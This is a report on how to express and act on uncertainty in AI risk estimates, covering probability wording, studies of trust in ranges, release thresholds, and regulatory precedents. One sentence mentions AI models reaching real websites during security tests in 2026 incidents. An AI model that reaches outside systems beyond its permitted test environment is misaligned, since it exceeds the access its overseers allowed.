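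Verbal limits are also easy to loosen without readers seeing by how much. Anthropic's threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people develop new kinds of biological or chemical weapon. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold, so they might well have met the old one. A company can loosen a numerical limit too, but if it went from 1% to 5%, readers could see how much more risk it had decided to accept.

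Anthropic does publish a score and a threshold when it has a suitable test. One of its internal benchmarks, CoBench, measures the share of past problems from its own research that a model diagnoses correctly. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could fully replace its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. These scores measure ability, not the probability of harm, but readers can see how far each model is from 85% and check whether the next one reaches it.

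Numbers help less with checking a rating of catastrophic risk after the fact, because a year without a catastrophe is almost equally likely whether the yearly risk is 0.01% or 1%. Checking estimates of smaller, more frequent events is more useful. If Anthropic had published an estimate of how often its models would reach real websites during security tests, readers could have compared it with the incidents of 2026 to see how far off it was and judge how much to trust the rest of the assessment.

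## How readers understand numerical ranges

A range such as 0.01% to 1% can tell readers more than "very low", but only if they understand it roughly as the analyst meant it. Psychologists have studied how people read probability words and ranges in climate reports, official statistics, weather forecasts and COVID-19 figures. Most participants were lay people, and none of the experiments described here used forecasts of AI risk.

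### One phrase, many probabilities

In 1951 CIA analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts, later recalled telling a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The official had understood much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

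Organizations have tried to standardize probability words with official scales, but the scales differ. *Likely* means 66 to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 66 to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60 to 90% for NATO, according to a comparison in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

Readers rarely follow a scale that defines probability words numerically. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought it was meant to convey. The IPCC defines "very likely" as more than 90%. Only 3% of the people who had not seen this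 definition gave a range entirely above 90%, compared with 6% of those who could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The test is strict, because a reader whose lowest value was 89% failed it, but many of the best estimates were also outside the official ranges.

People consistently understood "very likely" as less likely than the IPCC meant, and "very unlikely" as more likely. Health researchers have also found that people greatly overestimate the probabilities meant by words for unlikely events. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pools studies that asked people to put numbers on such words, and the average answer for "rare" was 10%. European medicine leaflets use "rare" for side effects that affect between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 patients, so a reader who takes it to mean 10% overestimates the risk at least a hundredfold.

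If people read AI risk reports the same way, a company that writes "very low" instead of "0.1%" to avoid alarming readers may alarm them more, because they might take "very low" to mean 5%.

### Printing numbers beside the words

Budescu, Por and two colleagues repeated the test on lay people in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). One group read IPCC sentences and had a table defining the terms. The other group saw the numbers beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes almost 11,000 responses. When the numbers were in the sentence, people's estimates were closer to the official meanings and varied less, and people distinguished better between terms. The terms also had more similar meanings across languages.

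Readers are more likely to interpret a probability term as intended when the numbers appear next to it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the US intelligence agencies' scale on 924 people online. Without definitions, 32% of interpretations matched the scale. Putting the numbers in brackets after each term raised this to 66%, but a table that readers had to click to open, or a note that appeared when they moved the mouse over the word, made little difference. Readers may likewise miss the intervals in charts like METR's, where they had to hover over a dot to see them.

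These gains are less impressive than they look because readers could get the right answer by copying the number on the screen, and a third of interpretations still did not match.

Another approach is to change the definitions to suit readers. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues set new boundaries between the terms based on the everyday meanings Americans give them. About 40% of interpretations from Britain and Australia matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. Budescu recommends revising the scale this way, printing a range beside every term, and letting authors narrow that range when they know more, for example "likely (65–75%)".

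A scale of verbal probabilities would work poorly for rare catastrophes even if everyone understood it. The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers all probabilities below 1%, so it would describe both the median superforecaster's 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI and the one-in-a-million estimate that some participants in the same tournament gave.

### What people take an interval to mean

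A range alone doesn't show which of its values are more likely. In three studies published in 2015, Nathan Dieckmann, Ellen Peters and Robin Gregory asked lay people how they pictured the values in a numerical range. Some thought all the values were about equally likely, and others thought the middle was more likely than the ends. People were more likely to picture something like a bell curve if they were better with numbers or if they saw a best estimate along with the range.

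A flat distribution and a bell curve both misrepresent a lopsided estimate. The 90% interval in the three-factor example runs from $44,000 to $23 million, with a median of $1 million. A reader who sees only the interval and considers every value in it equally likely would put the chance of a loss below $1 million at 4%, while the analyst puts it at 50%. A reader who imagines a bell curve would centre it on about $11.5 million, but the analyst sees only a 10% chance that the loss exceeds that amount. Readers need the median as well as the interval to avoid both mistakes.

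Readers may also treat the ends of a range as hard limits. In the same example, a reader who believes the loss cannot exceed $23 million will overlook the rare disasters that account for more than half of the expected cost.

Readers can also mistake a range of uncertainty for a description of what will happen. Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn found in 2013 that some people who saw a graphic of an 80% interval around a forecast temperature thought it showed the temperature rising and falling between two definite values over the day. People made this mistake mainly when they saw the graphic, not when they read the same numbers in text. Readers could misread AI forecasts in a similar way, though nobody appears to have measured this. They could take an arrival date of "2027 to 2050" to mean a transition that lasts 23 years, or a yearly loss of "$6 million to $1.4 billion" to mean the difference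 between a good year and a bad one.

### Whether people pick the end that suits them

In another set of experiments by Dieckmann and colleagues, people's beliefs about climate change and gun laws affected which values in a range they thought most likely. This is probably the most worrying result for AI forecasts, since readers of a range as wide as 0.1% to 20% could each find support for what they already thought.

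Using words instead of numbers does not solve the problem. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people's ideology and beliefs about climate change strongly predicted how they interpreted the IPCC's probability terms. A numerical range at least gives everyone the same two endpoints, and a central estimate leaves readers less freedom to choose a central value of their own.

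### Whether a range reduces trust

Many scientists and officials worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough test of this concern, with five experiments on 5,780 members of the public.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Another group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". This wording only mentions uncertainty, which is the seventh of the nine steps in the earlier framework. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no uncertainty,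 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

The pooled results of the four online experiments show the same pattern. The table gives effect sizes compared with mentioning no uncertainty, measured as the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of people's answers:

| Effect on | Range beside the estimate | Verbal statement |
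|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.15 is small. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person who saw no range has a 54% chance of trusting the number more than a random person who saw one. For the verbal statement, the chance is 65%.

In the third experiment, with 1,200 people, small differences in format affected trust in an estimate that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with an interval from 17,000 to 215,000. Printing the estimate with both ends of the interval did not significantly reduce trust. Writing the same information as "116,000 (±99,000)" significantly reduced it, as did giving the range without the estimate. Adding only the word "estimated" did not change trust, but readers also did not notice any uncertainty.

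The fourth experiment used a more divisive subject, migration from the EU, and a sample of 1,050 adults that matched the British population in age, gender and region. Only the explicit verbal statement reduced trust in the number. Opponents of immigration trusted the figures less than supporters did, but the two groups reacted to the range in the same way. This doesn't contradict Dieckmann's result, because people on both sides can trust a range equally and still disagree about which end is closer to the truth.

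In the fifth experiment, BBC News showed visitors to its website different versions of a real article in October 2019. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others read "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers in the analysis, the range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but did not measurably affect trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers chose to answer a survey and already thought well of the statisticians, so they may not be typical.

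Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies need hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while adding a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the source.

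Their second experiment is closer to risk forecasting. Some of its 2,309 British participants read an estimate of the past week's COVID-19 deaths, and others read a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the coming week, sometimes with a range of 371 to 1,081. People thought the forecast was more uncertain than the estimate, but did not trust it less. Adding a range did not reduce trust in either.

### Trusting a range without taking it in

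These results are reassuring for anyone who wants to publish ranges, but readers can trust a forecast without understanding its range. In the second experiment by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw the range did not think the forecast was any more uncertain than people who saw only the single figure, even though the upper end was nearly double the forecast. This may be partly because every version included the word "about". Still, trust may have held up partly because readers ignored the range.

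Van der Bles and colleagues found something similar in their second experiment, in which some of the 877 participants saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. People seem to notice that there is a range without judging whether it is wide, perhaps because they do not know what width to expect. An analyst whose range is unusually wide therefore has to say so, for example by adding that the true figure could easily be ten times higher.

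A careful reader *should* rely less on a number when its range is wide. The unemployment figure in the first experiment was accurate to within about 5%, so the verbal statement probably made people more doubtful than necessary. For an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 100, the same loss of trust might be appropriate, and readers whose trust was unchanged by the range would not have understood how uncertain the estimate was.

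The experiments also did not give readers the confidence level, which a good interval includes. The first experiment labelled the ends of a 95% confidence interval "minimum" and "maximum", which encourages readers to treat them as hard limits. The trust results therefore apply to ranges that looked more certain than they were, and adding "there is a 5% chance that the true figure is outside this range" might change them.

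### Contrary results

Some studies have found that expressing uncertainty reduces trust, including trust in forecasts. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020) reports five survey experiments on COVID-19 with more than 6,000 Americans, in which emphasizing the uncertainty of projections reduced trust in some contexts. Kerr and colleagues describe a similar result, in which people who saw a range for future deaths trusted scientists in general less than people who saw one number.

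Such findings are in the minority. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the 28 had found no effect individually. The result was the same for the seven studies without major design flaws. But most of the experiments used fictitious situations with no real communicator, so they provide little evidence about readers who already distrust a particular company.

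The kind of uncertainty may matter more than the amount. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), which drew on 43 articles, found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (effect size 0.09), while reporting a lack of consensus lowered it (−0.12). The earlier review by van der Bles and colleagues likewise describes research in which people trusted a source less when experts contradicted each other than when they all agreed that the answer was uncertain.

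Both effects are small, but the distinction is important for AI, where a range often shows how much experts disagree. Readers may find a panel less credible once they learn that its range came from disagreement. That would be a poor reason to hide the disagreement, because it affects how much readers should rely on the estimate.

Prior beliefs can also change how mentioning uncertainty affects trust. Dries and colleagues told 600 Americans either that a COVID-19 vaccine was linked to facial paralysis or that it was not. In a second experiment, they told 1,001 people about changes in extreme weather. Some people in each experiment also read that the evidence was uncertain, and why. Mentioning uncertainty reduced trust among people who already agreed with the evidence and increased it among people who did not. Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern, which Dries and colleagues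 suggest may be because the messages they used were not controversial enough.

If this applies to AI, admitting doubts about a high estimate may make it more believable to people who think the danger is exaggerated and less believable to people who are already worried. Dries and colleagues expressed uncertainty in words rather than ranges, so applying their result to numerical forecasts is a guess. They also describe an earlier experiment in which Republicans in particular viewed climate scientists more favourably when projections came with a 90% interval than when they came as a single figure.

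### When the estimate later changes

Most of these experiments measured trust immediately after people had read the text. AI forecasters often revise their estimates, so it also matters how readers react when a number changes. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* describes an online trial in which some people read an announcement that gave a vaccine's effectiveness as one figure, and others read one that gave a range and explained the uncertainty. Both groups then saw evidence that the vaccine worked less well. Trust in the government representative generally fell, but *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports that it fell less among people who had read the announcement with the range.

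In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues report an experiment with 800 people. A fictitious health authority announced that a vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation, and the finding later changed. Communicating uncertainty at the start similarly protected the authority against a loss of trust.

Neither experiment tested a range on its own. The first combined a range with an explanation and other wording, and the second concerned a yes-or-no finding. But both suggest that a revision to 2028 could hurt a forecaster who published only "2030" more than one who also gave an 80% interval. The benefit of giving an interval probably depends on whether journalists print it, and several newspapers had trouble even comparing the right dates from the forecasts behind *AI 2027*.

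### National security professionals

The people who act on risk reports are often officials rather than members of the public. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested national security professionals. Those who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who read them as words, and more open to gathering further information first. This contradicts a common argument against numerical probabilities, that they look scientific and make decision-makers too ready to act.

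But when the officials had to estimate probabilities themselves, answering in numbers made them more overconfident, especially those whose judgement was worst to begin with. Friedman and colleagues think training may correct this.

The two findings undermine the idea that a number will push officials into rash decisions, but support the worry that experts asked for numbers will give answers that are too extreme. In AI reports, precautions against overconfidence are therefore needed mainly when analysts question experts. Friedman and colleagues compared numbers with words, so their experiments do not show how officials interpret an interval or whether they notice its width.

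### From unemployment figures to AI forecasts

The results on probability words probably apply best to AI risk reports. Researchers have found that people interpret these words in widely different ways in climate science, medicine and intelligence work. This is true of professionals as well as lay people, and in many languages, so readers of AI reports probably also differ on what "very low" means.

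The results on trust are harder to extend to much wider ranges. The widest range in the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues reached about 10% above and below the estimate, and the top of the forecast range used by Kerr and colleagues was three times the bottom. The middle half of the epidemic forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected spanned a factor of 200. Readers might dismiss a range that wide because they think it means nobody knows anything, or they might ignore its width, as they did with unemployment.

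People can also gradually learn how far to trust weather forecasts because they see the weather that follows, but they get no such practice with forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe. The source matters too. The BBC experiment tested figures from official statisticians whom readers already trusted, while many AI risk estimates come from companies that sell AI or groups that campaign about its dangers.

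The closest evidence on AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, in which the median estimate of the probability of extinction fell sharply when the institute reworded the question. The survey tested how people state probabilities, not how they read them, but it suggests that many people have no firm sense of what a very small probability means. Readers may therefore need to see familiar risks beside a range such as 0.01% to 1% to understand how different its two ends are.

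## How decision-makers act on an uncertain estimate

An official who understands a range correctly still has to make a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a company will not release an AI model that has more than a 1% chance of causing a certain disaster within a year. Its analyst gives the risk a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.3% and a 95th percentile of 4.5% (these figures and the costs below are invented). The 95th percentile is 15 times the median, so σ is ln(15)/1.645, or about 1.65. The mean is 0.3% × exp(σ²/2), or about 1.16%.

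| Statistic | Value | Result against a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | Passes |
| Mean | 1.16% | Fails |
| 95th percentile | 4.5% | Fails |

The analyst also estimates a 23% chance that the risk is above 1%. The company can't tell from its rule whether it can release the model, because "above 1%" could refer to any of the figures in the table, and a usable rule has to specify which statistic it applies to.

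For a disaster that either happens or doesn't, the mean is the probability, so a limit stated simply as a probability is a limit on the mean. The median would stay at 0.3% even if the analyst decided the worst cases were ten times as risky. A limit on the 95th percentile adds a safety margin and, with this spread, is about four times as strict as a limit on the mean.

The choice of statistic also affects whether the company has a reason to test further. If more tests left the median at 0.3% but lowered the 95th percentile to 0.9%, the mean would fall to about 0.38% and the model would pass on all three statistics. Under a rule based on the median, the company would have gained nothing from those tests, because the model had already passed.

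### Four ways to decide

Suppose the disaster would cost $50 billion. The company can release the model now, release it with restrictions that cost $200 million and halve the risk, or spend $600 million on a delay that removes nine-tenths of the risk. The table adds the cost of each option to the expected loss that remains, for four values of the original risk:

| Option | Risk 0.02% (5th percentile) | Risk 0.3% (median) | Risk 1.16% (mean) | Risk 4.5% (95th percentile) |
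|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $10 million | $150 million | $580 million | $2,250 million |
| Restrict | $205 million | $275 million | $490 million | $1,325 million |
| Delay | $601 million | $615 million | $658 million | $825 million |

A company that compares risk with a threshold might take the cheapest option that meets the 1% limit. If the limit applies to the median, it releases the model now. If the limit applies to the mean, it adds the restrictions, which lower the mean to 0.58%. If the limit applies to the 95th percentile, it has to delay, because the 95th percentile is still 2.25% with the restrictions. The analyst has to supply the statistic specified in the rule, for the same event and period as the limit. Outsiders can easily check whether the company followed the rule, but the threshold doesn't reflect each option's cost or the model's benefits.

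Weighing expected losses takes costs into account. At the mean risk, the restrictions are the cheapest option, at $490 million. Someone who used the median by mistake would release the model now. The analyst has to estimate the mean loss and how much each option would reduce it. If the disaster would do more damage in the cases where it is more likely, multiplying the mean probability by the mean damage understates the expected loss, so the analyst has to multiply probability by damage in each case and then average the results. Someone also has to put a dollar value on deaths and other harms that have no market price, and people may dispute those values more than the probability.

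The company could also pay for a study of the risk before choosing. If it knew the true risk, it would release the model now when the risk is below 0.8%, delay when it is above 2%, and restrict in between. Under the analyst's distribution, there is a 72% chance that the restrictions would waste money and a 12% chance that a delay would be better. Averaged over that distribution, knowing the true risk would save about $210 million compared with restricting the model regardless of the risk. That is the most the company should pay for a study, and a real study would be worth less because it would leave some doubt. A study that could not change the choice would be worth nothing for this decision, however much it narrowed the range.

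To judge whether gathering more information is worthwhile, an analyst has to say which findings are possible, how likely each one is and how much it would change the estimate. Murray and colleagues point out that a detailed risk model can show where another test of an AI system would reduce the uncertainty most. Officials may be open to this approach, since the national security professionals in Friedman's experiments were more willing to gather information when they saw numerical probabilities.

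People who do not trust any single distribution can look for an option that does tolerably across the whole range. One way is to use minimax regret, which selects the option that could fall least far short of the best choice in hindsight. Releasing the model now costs $1,425 million more than delaying if the risk turns out to be 4.5%, while delaying costs $591 million more than releasing now if the risk turns out to be 0.02%. Minimax regret selects the restrictions because they are never more than $500 million worse than the best option.

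This method needs only a credible lower and upper end from the analyst, but its result depends heavily on them. If the upper end were 10% instead of 4.5%, the restrictions could turn out $1,600 million worse than a delay, and the method would select the delay. The ends of a range are usually its least certain part, so the decision still depends on judgement about unlikely cases.

### Why the limit should come first

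*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that setting limits in advance guards against motivated reasoning. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it. If its managers see the estimates before they have a rule, they can argue that 0.3% is the figure that counts, or that 2% was always a more sensible limit. Either argument may sound reasonable, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the managers would have made it if the numbers had been different. Anthropic's change from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" in its threshold for biological weapons raises this suspicion, whether or not the company had good reasons for it.

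An analyst who knows that the fixed limit is 1% may be tempted to adjust uncertain inputs until the estimate is 0.9%. Companies can reduce this problem by publishing the inputs and by having different people set the limit and make the estimate. A company can still change the limit later, but it has to do so openly and give a reason.

### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for the frequency of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats badly. If 100 reactors only just met this limit, they would average one damaged core a century. The limit supports two broader goals, adopted in a 1986 policy statement, that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of accidental death or to their risk of fatal cancer. The statement requires analysts to use mean estimates when they compare a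 plant with these two goals.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two levels for the yearly risk of accidents that would eventually kill 100 people or more. It expects a new plant's risk to be below 1 in 100,000, and it generally stops asking for improvements below 1 in 10 million. Between the two, operators have to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This approach combines a threshold with a weighing of costs. Small errors in the estimate matter less as a result, because a plant just inside the limit still has to improve.

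In aviation, any failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Murray and colleagues convert this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Regulators derived the limit from past records, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours. A tenth of these were due to faults in the aircraft's systems, or about one per 10 million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic faults and divided that rate equally among them, so the limit applies to each fault rather than to the whole aircraft.

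*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD article on the AI Action Summit, warns against applying risk limits from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to AI too readily. Aircraft makers can test a part thousands of times and check their predictions against millions of flights, but AI developers have no comparable tests or records for catastrophes. Nuclear power is a closer precedent because core damage is also too rare to measure directly, so engineers have to estimate its frequency from models. But they can at least measure how often pumps and valves fail.

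### Proposed limits for AI

Most limits that AI companies have set for themselves concern what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, states in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that all the safety frameworks include predefined thresholds, which inform decisions about developing and releasing models. A company that finds its model has crossed a threshold looks more closely at the risk and may strengthen its safeguards. Murray and colleagues object to these thresholds because they do not measure the risk itself.

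Koessler and colleagues would keep thresholds for capabilities but derive them from a limit on risk. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which capabilities would push risk past that limit, and test for those. They recommend using estimates of AI risk to inform decisions but not to determine them, because they think the estimates are still too unreliable.

Suppose a regulator set a limit of 1% on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biological risk survey, the median expert put that chance at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if safeguards were also in place. Going by the medians, companies could release such a model only with the safeguards. But a few high answers could push the mean above 1% even with safeguards, so the regulator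 would have to choose how to combine the experts' answers before seeing them.

There is no agreed risk threshold for advanced AI, and Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, describe it as unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. Borrowing a threshold from another industry does not solve the problem, because the harms can differ greatly in scale. A nuclear core-damage limit covers an accident that usually kills few people, while some AI risk estimates concern the death of most of humanity. A limit of 1 in 10,000 might be sensible for core damage but far too lax for deaths on that scale.

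### The EU Code of Practice

Developers of the most advanced models can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to comply with their obligations under the AI Act. Companies that sign the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission, July 2025) agree to estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic" risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. The estimate can be a probability distribution or entirely verbal. The Code's examples include "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high", and a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros.

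Companies also have to define risk tiers in advance and explain why using them keeps the risk acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The Code defines the tiers by capabilities and lets companies add estimates of risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarizes this measure as a call for "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", which makes it sound stricter than it is. CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Lohn works, explains that companies have to compare their risk estimates with the tiers. That comparison is not straightforward when the estimate is in euros and the tier is a list of model capabilities.

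The Code deals with uncertainty mainly through a "safety margin", which companies must include when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for a model's abilities improving after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and for people getting round the safeguards. It must also account for how accurate similar assessments have been, so companies have a reason to record their estimates in a form they can check later. The Code does not specify the size of the margin or which statistic to use. A company could satisfy this part by requiring the 95th percentile of its estimate to be below its limit, or by explaining in words why it thinks its tests were cautious enough.

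The Code is more specific about timing. Companies estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and combined forecasts, but they must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

A company that has signed the Code may go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risk acceptable. Before it puts the model on the market, it sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this judgement, details the safety margin, explains how it made the decision and states when the justification would no longer hold. In a good report on the earlier example, the company would say that the restrictions are enough if the mean risk is 1.16% but not if new evidence doubles it, because half of 2.32% is above the limit. These reports could eventually show whether numerical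 estimates affect releases, but the Code does not require companies to publish the reports in full.

No leading AI company appears to have published a release decision based on an estimated probability of harm. The companies publish test scores, capability thresholds and verbal ratings. Anthropic's CoBench threshold is a number fixed in advance, but it is a limit on capability rather than risk.

### Officials who have read or cited forecasts

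US Vice President JD Vance is the best-known official to have read an AI forecast. In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*, he said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," referring to *AI 2027* and Daniel Kokotajlo. Axios' *First look* also reports that Vance read *AI 2027*.

Neither report shows what Vance took from the forecast's numbers. When Douthat had Kokotajlo on the show, the introduction gave 2027 as the date by which "some kind of machine god may be with us". That was only the single most likely year, and Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a prominent note saying so to *AI 2027* in November 2025, six months after the Rome interview.

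Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance did not know, and worried that China would carry on. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* concludes that AI 2027 completely failed to make Vance take a pause seriously. A commenter replied that getting the vice president even to treat a pause as conceivable would be a great success for any piece of writing. But Douthat brought up the pause, and nobody has compared Vance's answer with what he thought before reading AI 2027. The exchange is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of AI 2027 on Vance, though it is good evidence that he read it.

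A briefing in spring 2026 had a clearer effect. *Anthropic's Mythos throws White House AI strategy into 'chaos'* (Gokmen, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says a White House briefing heightened Vance's concern about AI that can find software flaws by itself. In April, Vance warned the heads of the leading AI companies that local governments were unprepared for the resulting cyberattacks. Officials asked Anthropic to pause a wider release of its Mythos model to operators of critical infrastructure, and the White House began considering an executive order on oversight of the most advanced models. These steps came soon after the briefing and dealt with the same danger, so the briefing probably influenced them. But the article describes alarm about what an existing model could do and mentions no probability or arrival date.

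By September 2026, Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade was in the news. Antena 3's *„Dacă tot creați monstrul lui Frankenstein, opriți-vă*, citing the Guardian, reports that Vance rejected calls for global regulation that week and told companies to stop if they believed they were building Frankenstein's monster. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* reports that later that month he said a machine takeover was "not gonna happen" and called hacking the most obvious danger so far. He also opposed a "massive new regulatory regime". More than a year after reading *AI 2027*, Vance publicly dismissed the kind of outcome it describes. The forecast could still have made him quicker to act on Mythos, but no public evidence shows that it did.

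Officials can also cite a forecast to support something they already want. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued for a more flexible EU budget by saying that the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it to do so in 2026. She gave a single date with no range, though saying that nobody knew the date would have supported her case at least as well. Lina Khan similarly used her figure of 15% to describe her attitude to AI, not to explain a decision.

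Researchers would need a record of what the official intended beforehand, or of what they would have done if the number had been different, to show that an estimate changed a decision. Such records are rare in politics. A limit set in advance is one, because anyone can see from it which estimates would have led to a different choice.

The forecasters do not assume officials will follow their advice. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed slowing AI development so that superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience was "probably not going to listen".

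### Manski on unwarranted certainty

Officials often ask for a single number, and analysts often give them one. The economist Charles Manski repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which President Lyndon Johnson said "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number" to an economist who had presented a forecast as a range.

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), Manski criticizes analysts who give policymakers a single number without a range. His main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how proposed US laws would affect the budget. In March 2010 it predicted that President Obama's health reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The result depended on how millions of patients, employers and insurers would respond to the law, but the office gave no range for the total. Manski objects that the figure looked far more certain than anyone's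 knowledge could justify, though he does not accuse the office of bias. He contrasts it with the Bank of England, which publishes its inflation forecasts as charts with ranges that widen over time.

The office could publish a range beside its central estimate. The usual defence of publishing only one figure is that a budget process needs an agreed number, but that may only be a reason to designate a central estimate for official purposes. Similarly, a company with a 1% limit needs one named statistic to compare with the limit, but its managers also need the range to see how easily the result could change.

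Manski also describes "dueling certitudes", in which two analysts make strong but different assumptions and reach opposite conclusions, each without expressing much doubt. In the 1990s, one study found that treating cocaine users was a much better use of public money than attacking the drug trade abroad, and another found that attacking the trade was cost-effective. A reader of only one study would have felt sure of the answer, and a politician who saw both could choose the one that suited them.

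The same could happen with AI if one forecaster gives only 2028 as the arrival date and another gives only 2045. Manski recommends starting with weak assumptions that most people accept, reporting the range they imply, and then showing how stronger assumptions would narrow it. An analyst could first report the range of arrival dates that follows if AI abilities keep growing at a rate between their slowest and fastest recent rates, and only then add a view about whether growth will accelerate.

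### Acting before anyone knows the date

Officials can also misuse an honest range. In his Forethought essay describing Kokotajlo's broad distribution, Toby Ord warns against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date one likes. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider that outcome credible. The town will probably be safe, but a 20% chance of an eruption is more than enough to justify planning an evacuation.

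Decision-makers can also err by waiting until the experts agree. Waiting makes sense when better evidence will arrive in time to use it, but Ord expects the uncertainty about AI to last until the events themselves, when only crude, hurried responses will be possible. Paying for more studies can still make sense, but the results must arrive before the decision is made.

Ord recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into the early arrival of transformative AI than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge more, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on an early date. Some of the most valuable projects, such as founding a research field or training for a new career, take years to produce results. A book needs about five years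 to have much influence. Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

One reader accepted most of this but argued that most people working on AI risk should still concentrate on early dates, because fewer people have prepared for early arrival and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. The reader also thinks that early arrival is more dangerous, and that work aimed at it will mostly remain useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at later arrival is less likely to be useful if AI comes early.

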